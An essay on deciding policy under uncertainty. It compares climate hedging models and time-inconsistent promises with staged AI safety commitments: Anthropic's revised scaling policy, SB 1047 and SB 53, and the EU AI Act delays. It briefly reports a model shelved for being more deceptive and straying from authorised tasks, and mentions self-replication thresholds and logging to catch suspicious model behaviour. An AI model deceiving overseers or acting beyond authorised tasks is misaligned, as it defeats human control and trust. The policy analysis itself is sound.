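The modellers had to choose the year in which people would learn how harmful climate change is. *Sequential Climate Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Valverde, Jacoby and Kaufman, describes Manne and Richels's model, in which energy companies and users make their decisions for 2000 to 2020 without this knowledge. In 2020 they learn whether the potential for damage is low, moderate or high. If it is low, there are no limits on emissions from then on. If it is moderate or high, world emissions have to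 fall to 20% or 50% below their 1990 level, respectively. Valverde and colleagues built a similar but more detailed model in which people learn the potential for damage earlier.

Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, used the approach to ask whether expecting better information is a reason to do less now. Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, used it to ask what happens if later governments find it hard to change course.

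| Study | Published | Year in which the news was due |
|---|---|---|
| Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger | 1992 | 2002 |
| Manne and Richels | 1992 | 2020 |
| The seven modelling teams | 1996 | Just after 2020 |
| Valverde and colleagues | 1999 | 2010 |
| Webster | 2000 | 2020 |
| Webster | 2008 | 2030 |

These dates were simplifications that nobody offered as forecasts. But a reader who relied on the latest study at any time would have expected to wait another 10 to 30 years for decisive information. According to Aldy and Stavins, Nordhaus wrote in 1977 that an efficient policy needed little change in energy use for 20 to 40 years. His later work recommended much faster cuts.

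Parson and Karwat advise governments not to count on decisive news. Because of how climate sensitivity depends on feedbacks, even much better knowledge of the feedbacks narrows the estimate only a little. Research can also lead people further from the truth for years, which they call negative learning. This has happened with projections of ozone loss and with the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They recommend policies that turn out tolerably under many outcomes, and research into what a later government would most need to know.

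Even if news were coming, it would not follow that governments should do less in the meantime. In his 2000 paper Webster compared a government that will know the truth about climate damage by its second decision with one that will still be guessing. He found that knowing the truth later can justify more action now, less, or the same. It changes the first decision only if that decision affects what an extra ton of emissions will cost in the second period. In symbols, if *C* is the cost in the second period and *x₁* and *x₂* are the emissions in the two periods, the prospect of learning makes no difference when

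*∂²C / ∂x₁∂x₂ = 0*

When there is such a link, the answer depends on whether the government would regret emitting too much more than it would regret spending money on cuts that proved unnecessary. A small chance of very great damage makes the regret over emissions larger, so the prospect of learning is then a reason to cut more at first.

Webster used a model from MIT to test whether the prospect of learning more should change early climate policy. Rich countries in the model could choose anything between no limits and a freeze on emissions at their Kyoto level. The best choice for the first decade was no limits, whether or not the government would learn anything later. To find a case where learning changed that choice, he had to assume an 85% chance that the climate was highly sensitive, an 85% chance that the oceans were slow to absorb CO2, and a chance of high damage between 95% and 97.5%.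 When he added a rough link that made later cuts cheaper after early policy, the prospect of learning changed the best choice in many more cases, sometimes toward stricter limits and sometimes toward looser ones.

Webster concluded that people who disagree about whether to wait for more data mostly disagree about the costs of emissions cuts and the damage from warming. This weakens the argument of politicians who gave better science as their reason for waiting. Very little early action was the best policy in some models, but in Webster's work that was because damage looked modest and cuts looked expensive. The prospect of better science had almost no effect on the result.

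Learning may even make agreement harder. Parson and Karwat mention several simple models of negotiations in which the prospect of better information makes countries less willing to cooperate, and everyone ends up worse off as a result. Nearly all the hedging studies used models with a single decision-maker, where this cannot happen.

### Policies that are hard to change

In Webster's 2008 paper, the world sets one policy for 2010 to 2030, learns whether climate damage is high, and sets another for 2030 to 2100. The chance of high damage is 18.5%. If the government can choose the second policy freely, the best carbon price for 2010 is zero.

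Webster then made policy path dependent in two ways. The first adds a cost that grows with the square of the change in policy between the two periods. The second, like the toy example, leaves the later policy to chance. The later government picks the best policy with some probability, and otherwise picks one near the policy already in force. Under either method, slight path dependence raised the best opening price from zero to about $5 per ton of carbon, which would lower world emissions in 2030 by about 5% and consumption by 0.05%. In a version with three periods and somewhat stronger path dependence, the best price was $6 to $8 per ton of carbon.

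These are still very low prices, within or close to the range that the seven teams had recommended in 1996. Webster's result therefore strongly supports starting with some price, rather than none as the United States was doing at the time, but gives little support for starting with a high one. He also ran a case with cheaper emissions cuts, in which a high opening price was best, and there path dependence lowered the opening price because a government that starts too strictly may also get stuck. Political inertia therefore moves the best opening price towards the middle in both cases.

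Research is also less valuable to a government that cannot act on the findings. In the version where later policy can change freely, knowing the truth from the beginning was worth $79 billion. When the old policy entirely determined the new one, it was worth less than half as much.

### Promises that governments have a reason to break

Inertia is only part of the problem, because later governments may also have good reasons to do less than an earlier one promised. Economists call a plan time inconsistent if it looks best when a government makes it but no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

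*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) describes how time inconsistency can undermine a carbon tax. A government announces a high tax so that firms will invest in clean equipment. Once they have invested, the tax has served that purpose, and the government can lower it to cut energy bills and win votes. Firms expect this, so they do not invest.

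Suppose a firm can spend $3 million on equipment that would avoid 10,000 tons of CO2 a year for ten years. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, the equipment would save $5 million in tax, ignoring interest, so it would pay for itself. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that the next government will abolish the tax as soon as it takes office, the expected saving is $2.5 million, less than the equipment costs, so the firm keeps its old equipment. The tax then raises bills without lowering emissions much, which gives the next government another reason to abolish it.

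Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, trace the problem to governments having several aims and to energy investments that firms cannot undo. They compare it with monetary policy, where governments used to promise low inflation and then print money before elections. Many countries dealt with that by giving an independent central bank control of interest rates, and the three economists propose a similar institutional remedy for carbon.

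Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, reviewed 72 articles on long-term environmental policy and found that governments have given experts much less authority over climate policy than over monetary policy. They observe that even the EU has no independent climate regulator. The EU's market stability reserve withdraws emissions permits by formula, but governments and the European Parliament can rewrite the formula and are now deciding whether to.

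A government can also influence its successors by changing what they inherit. Harstad's *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (2020) shows that politicians who fear losing power have a reason to subsidise green technology, because a successor who inherits it will find it easier to act sustainably. The best subsidies are larger for technologies that last longer or make further investment more worthwhile. He estimates that this motive can justify subsidies about as large as those that pollution itself justifies. Parson and Karwat similarly argue that a government that does not expect its successors to do their share should spend more now on whatever will make their choices cheaper, even if the same spending would look premature to a planner who controlled the whole century.

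Treaties might serve the same purpose. Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* models leaders who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. Such leaders gain from a treaty that constrains policy at home, and the model predicts that more countries will therefore sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. This may help explain why the United States joined the Paris Agreement twice. The two departures fit the model less well, since a treaty that the next president can leave doesn't constrain policy for long.

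Announcing a gentle start with strict rules later may also lead owners of coal, oil and gas to sell more before the rules arrive, an effect economists call the green paradox. The evidence that Sprinz and Tørstad review suggests that high extraction costs and limited capacity often keep the effect small.

### Small steps that build support

The argument so far assumes a fixed chance of follow-through, but the first step may change that chance. In the toy example, a cut of 2 that raised it from a half to nine tenths would lower the expected cost from 44 to about 25. That is a larger reduction than almost doubling the cut would bring.

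Political scientists have argued for years that early climate policy can lead to stricter policy later. Sprinz and Tørstad summarise 2015 work by Jonas Meckling and colleagues on how clean-energy interests win political arguments once they outweigh the older energy industries. Early support helps clean-energy industries grow, and they then defend stricter policy. In 2018, Michael Pahle and colleagues, including Meckling, proposed that governments order their policies so that each one removes an obstacle to the next, using Germany and California as examples.

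Other research in the review supports this. When most citizens have put their own money into green technology, their votes can keep a policy in place without any formal commitment. Dutch households with solar panels long kept a generous subsidy in place, though parliament has since voted to end it in 2027. Compensation can also change how people vote. Spanish coal workers who received a transition agreement gave more support to the government that had negotiated it, whereas drivers affected by Milan's ban on polluting cars received no compensation and moved towards the populist Lega.

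The weakness of the theory is that a mild policy may win support only because it is mild. Sprinz and Tørstad report a study of firms in the European permit market by Federica Genovese and Endre Tvinnereim. High-emitting firms supported the lenient early market more strongly than low-emitting ones did, but opposition grew as the market became stricter, particularly among high emitters that were considering moving abroad. Their early support got the market built but did not carry over to the stricter version.

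The cases from the earlier history divide roughly as follows.

| Early step | What came next | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for solar panels in Germany, then China | Panels cheap enough to spread without a carbon price | Small steps can make later ones easier |
| European permit market, 2005 | Cheap permits for thirteen years, then much stricter rules, now a partial retreat | The same, slowly, with opposition rising along with the price |
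| Sweden's carbon tax, 1991 | A sixfold rise | Little about small steps, since the tax started high |
| British Columbia's carbon tax, 2008 | A freeze once the schedule ended, some further increases, then repeal for consumers | A step can stall where it stops |
| Canada's fuel charge, 2019 | A steeper schedule, then repeal | Follow-through can begin and still fail |
| Bush's voluntary target, 2002 | A later goal with a new condition attached | A small step can replace the larger one |

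The steps that lasted left something valuable behind. Solar subsidies left factories and cheaper panels, and the European market left companies with permits they had reason to defend, an effect Parson and Karwat describe. Bush's registry left only credits, which were worthless without real limits on emissions. These are a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits Harstad's theory and Webster's. It also suggests that two first steps of the same size and cost can have very different chances of leading to a second.

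### Strict targets and follow-through

None of this shows that governments would have done better with strict targets. Canada dropped its Kyoto target, and the United States dropped its 2021 pledge at the next change of president. The United States had also promised at Rio to aim for 1990 emission levels by 2000, but it let emissions grow. The theory of time inconsistency would lead us to expect such failures, since it applies to any promise that a later government has to keep.

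A strict target with a distant date is also less strict than it looks. The government that announces it can do very little and leave the expensive part to whoever is in office when the date approaches. In the toy example, this is a first cut of 0 with a promise of strict cuts later. Many of the net-zero targets countries have adopted since 2015 are like this, and Sprinz and Tørstad report serious ambiguities in their timing, legal status and oversight. They also cite evidence that long-term targets reassure investors and can reduce backsliding, so the promise may have some effect even without an early cut.

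One weakness of the moderate hedge is that it has no deadline. Bush promised to do more "as science justifies" but set no date, whereas everyone can see when a country has missed a dated target. Even so, publicly missing its target did not make Canada cut its emissions.

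## Stepwise AI safety rules and company commitments since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have adopted several rules that start light and are supposed to get stricter. The EU's stricter duties take effect on set dates. Companies' stricter rules mostly take effect when something triggers them, such as a new model showing a dangerous ability in testing. How easily the stricter stage can be delayed depends partly on who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and on what happens under each rule if nobody decides anything.

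### If-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024) describes an if-then commitment as a company's promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, its developer must be able to block such requests and keep thieves from copying the model. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he noted that people don't have to agree on whether such dangers are close, only on what to do if one appears.

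In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to make promises of this kind together. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies said they would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them, and reports that they left the risk thresholds to the next summit, in France. The UK government announced that 27 countries would also work out shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the pledges but told Tech Monitor that they would have to be accompanied by regulation.

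The companies did much of what they had promised, and by the end of 2025 about a dozen had published a safety framework. The governments mostly did not keep their promises, and their Paris summit in February 2025 set no thresholds. It ended with a general declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, so its policy has the longest record. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer quotes its central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

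The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy was looser in its details. Under the 2023 version, a model that could copy itself and gather resources without human help would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic now required only more testing for this ability at the level it had first considered. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far from any threshold, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists small lapses from the first year. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

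Anthropic's safety trigger worked in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its third level of safeguards against help with weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but being unable to rule this out was enough. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed that level's security requirements, which no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few disloyal employees made little difference to it.

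The next threshold was harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

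Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth much. In its defence, Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors ignored similar rules. OpenAI had put a comparable clause in its own framework in April 2025. But many readers had taken the commitment to pause as unconditional, and Anthropic had done little to correct them.

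Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since 8 July, compares with the earlier ones as follows.

| Part of the policy | Before February 2026 | Since July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weakened |
| Protections against help with weapons for people with basic training | Required above a threshold, active since May 2025 | Maintain or improve them | Kept |
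| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Specified for each level | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the industry; less for Anthropic alone | Weakened |
| Public account of the risks | Reports tied to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, as well as reports on new models | Added |
| Outside review | Experts consulted | Compulsory for the most capable models if the public report hides important facts | Added |
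| Public safety goals | None required | A roadmap, which Anthropic grades but does not treat as binding | Added |

Anthropic must now delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the risks are under control. In the second case, Anthropic has to match them. The first condition plainly isn't met, since OpenAI and Google are close behind, and there is little sign that the second is. Anthropic can still choose to pause at any time, as it made explicit in April 2026.

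Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If part of their justification for going ahead is that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve. Outside review is new and seems to have some effect. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the research section of the first Risk Report and published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

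### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Since the rewrite, the main research threshold has been a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI's own help as a plausible major cause. Anthropic treats progress as multiplicative, so doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth into one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power and use it 3 times as efficiently, effective computing grows by a factor of 9 each year. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

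In July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition again. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI's help keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been. Under the July wording this does not meet the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress will go on accelerating. That is a reasonable reading of what the threshold is for, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

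*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned against this. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models.

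Acting on a forecast is sensible here because by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if the company shares it, and Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models from the public, saying they could help competitors.

Meeting the threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' motives, and a team that finds more flaws in its safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. For the industry, it recommends security that can withstand well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on a RAND Corporation scale.

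Until February, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold. It is unclear whether the old policy would have forced a pause, since Anthropic might have finished the safeguards in time. Some of the new duties may not apply yet. Outside review is compulsory only for reports on a model that has itself met the threshold, and Anthropic said the day before the filing that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not.

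### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of test results. Reuters reported the decision in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

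This is the clearest case so far of a company stopping a flagship model because of a poor safety result, and it happened during a commercial race. OpenAI lost fairly little time, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI had itself set the standard, run the tests and judged the results, so a less careful management could have released the model without breaking any promise that outsiders could enforce.

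### California's two laws

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026, and a state agency would have updated the definition of covered models from 2027.

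Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by size, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also said California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of experts for advice. Large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, but it is hard to tell how much this influenced the veto.

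Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It drops the earlier bill's auditors, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Each company writes its own safeguards, so the law mostly makes voluntary frameworks like those from Seoul enforceable. This is a gain, since a company that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. But a company that openly weakens its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, can still comply if it publishes the change and its reasons.

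SB 53 also does little to ensure that further rules follow. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators can ignore the advice. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. She had negotiated it down to roughly match California's, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

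### The EU's dates

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages on set dates. Its bans on a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The heaviest duties are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Their makers have to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, and needed no further vote, like the yearly fall in the EU's cap on emissions.

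An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. That was a real problem, though it could also have helped legislators who wanted a delay for other reasons. The duties will apply from the new dates unless the EU votes to change them again.

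The same amendment also made parts of the Act stricter. It banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban, which the original Act had not scheduled, has applied since 2 December 2026, only four months after the amendment came into force. Legislators were responding to a harm that already had victims, and few companies would defend such apps in public.

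### The calls of 2026 for a slower pace

AI developers began asking for stricter limits in 2026, though usually on the condition that everyone accept them. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not propose a limit.

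In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) adds that Congress already had a bill with the antitrust protection the companies wanted, but that the House was preparing to vote that week on data centres' power bills.

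Sacks had a point, since nothing stopped Anthropic from slowing down. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, as Anthropic had argued in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not limit its pace unless the other companies did too, though it would admit outside evaluators on its own.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wanted Congress to require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

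- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators must work inside the companies with the access of an employee
- a new model may not help to build its successor until a waiting period has passed
- the government can hold back training that is too risky

Amodei suggested a 60- to 90-day wait for models much stronger than earlier ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors didn't expect the measures to cost much.

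Critics attacked the proposals from opposite sides. Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that write them. In October he had objected to a bill Anthropic had drafted that would have covered every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the leading companies but that a fixed threshold would eventually catch ordinary start-ups. That objection is fair because computing gets cheaper every year, but a law can address it by letting the threshold rise.

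Others thought the proposals much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei wants to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

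Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

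OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, in which two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would score 10.

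Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later and offered to cooperate, but he doubted that perplexity was a good measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. A limit of this kind would need a better measure, and the companies have not yet agreed on one.

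Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the Congress that meets in January 2027 to want strict rules, but any bill would have to get past a president who prefers light rules. Londono, who works for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this conflict will produce a modest law.

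### Dates, triggers, judges and defaults

The table shows what would bring in the stricter stage of each measure and what happens if nobody acts.

| Measure | Date | Trigger | Judge | Default | Did the stricter step come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025 for thresholds | Risks a company can't reduce enough | The company | Work continues | Many companies published frameworks; governments set no thresholds |
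| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Regular tests | A dangerous capability | Anthropic | The model waits for safeguards | Yes, in May 2025; Anthropic later dropped the pause |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | A dangerous capability or a doubled pace of progress | Anthropic, with some outside review | Work continues | Threshold met in November 2026; no pause required |
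| OpenAI's release standards | None | Poor test results | OpenAI | OpenAI decides | Yes, for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Audits from 2026 | An unreasonable risk of great harm | Developers, then auditors and courts | The duties apply | No, vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yearly advice from 2027 | None | The legislature | The light duties continue | Not yet |
| EU high-risk duties | August 2026, now December 2027 and August 2028 | None | Not needed | The duties apply | Postponed |
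| EU nudification ban | December 2026 | None | Not needed | The ban applies | Yes |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | None | None | None | Work continues | No |
| Amodei's proposals, 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A much stronger model | The government | The wait applies | Only Anthropic's 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, 2026 | None | A model reaches an agreed limit | Not settled | The model stays within the limit | No |

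Cost seems to explain the last column better than the design of the rules. The weapons safeguards block a narrow set of requests, the shelved model had a successor within weeks, and the banned apps had few defenders. The pause, the duties in SB 1047 and the EU's high-risk rules would have cost large companies, or thousands of smaller ones, much more, and none has yet taken effect. But about a dozen measures over three years is a small sample, and the EU's high-risk rules may still take effect on their new dates.

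## How far the climate record applies to AI

In both climate and AI policy, stricter measures that would cost companies a lot have usually come late or not at all. Researchers disagree about how much further the similarity goes. They mostly argue about what a government should do before it has good evidence of harm.

### The dispute over evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Climate economists faced the same dilemma and recommended hedging moderately. The report describes the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

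Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence can be a way to delay, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did for decades. To show how familiar the language is, they print three quotations without names: a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations sound alike, but similar wording is weak evidence of a similar motive, and someone who says the science is uncertain may be right. Franta's history of the oil industry's consultants is more persuasive because it traces who paid them.

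Casper and colleagues also report financial ties to industry. They mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others, which said that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to technology companies that the article didn't disclose. A note added later said that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

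Several of the same people went on to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the advice Governor Newsom had asked for when he vetoed SB 1047. By then the two camps were closer than the quarrel suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and they want governments to speed up evidence gathering through tests, public disclosure and protection for outside researchers.

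Casper and colleagues want much the same, and they add a useful distinction. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules limit how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one, a public institute that studies AI risks. (California has since required incident reports and whistleblower protection.)

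The climate record is a warning about Casper and colleagues' plan, because gathering evidence is only the research half of the moderate hedge. Bush's 2002 climate plan paid for research and a voluntary registry, and no carbon price followed. Casper and colleagues would reply that their rules do more than a registry, since courts could compare one company's safety records with its competitors'. That seems right, and the prospect of such comparisons may explain why lawyers advise companies against writing dangers down.

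### Likening AI to climate change, and refusing to

Some climate specialists think AI is the more urgent case. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids". It borrows a 2014 argument from the economist Martin Weitzman that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong action if it is bad enough. The seven modelling teams' bad case cost the world only a share of its output, and at a probability of 0.25% it barely raised the early carbon tax. The same probability matters far more if the bad case is human extinction.

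Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners had to redesign them first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If harms spread this slowly, governments can regulate them as they appear, the way they regulated automated trading after a sudden stock market crash in 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that reduce uncertainty and help society absorb shocks. They think drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

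*AI as Normal Technology* has good evidence on adoption, but that evidence is more relevant to some risks than others. Slow spread through the economy offers little protection against a few people who use a capable model to attack a power grid. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual. The original essay's judgment that AI had a modest effect on real software engineering is also out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

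Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can attach a meaningful probability to an AI catastrophe. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, they contrast such estimates with the data insurers use to set prices. The size of a hedge depends on the probability. In the toy example with a task of 10, a one-in-four chance of bad news justified a first cut of 2, while a one-in-twenty chance would justify only about 0.5. But the climate modellers had no record of past catastrophes either, and took their probabilities from surveys of experts. If such guesses are too weak to justify strict rules, they can't show that light rules are enough either.

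### Economic models of a risky technology

Economists have begun to model the choice directly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the probability *μ* that the technology is dangerous changes at the rate

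*−λ × μ × (1 − μ)*

where *λ* is how quickly a disaster would arrive if there were going to be one. In their example *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

They also assume that half of the sectors could not go back and that a disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay gives up little of the long-run gain in a fast-growing economy. The first sector should switch only after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one.

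Little is lost by waiting in this model because of two assumptions. The first is that people learn over time whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. The seven modelling teams assumed something similar when they set a date on which everyone would learn the truth about the climate. The second is that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it, so a delay means missing only the gains from the years in between.

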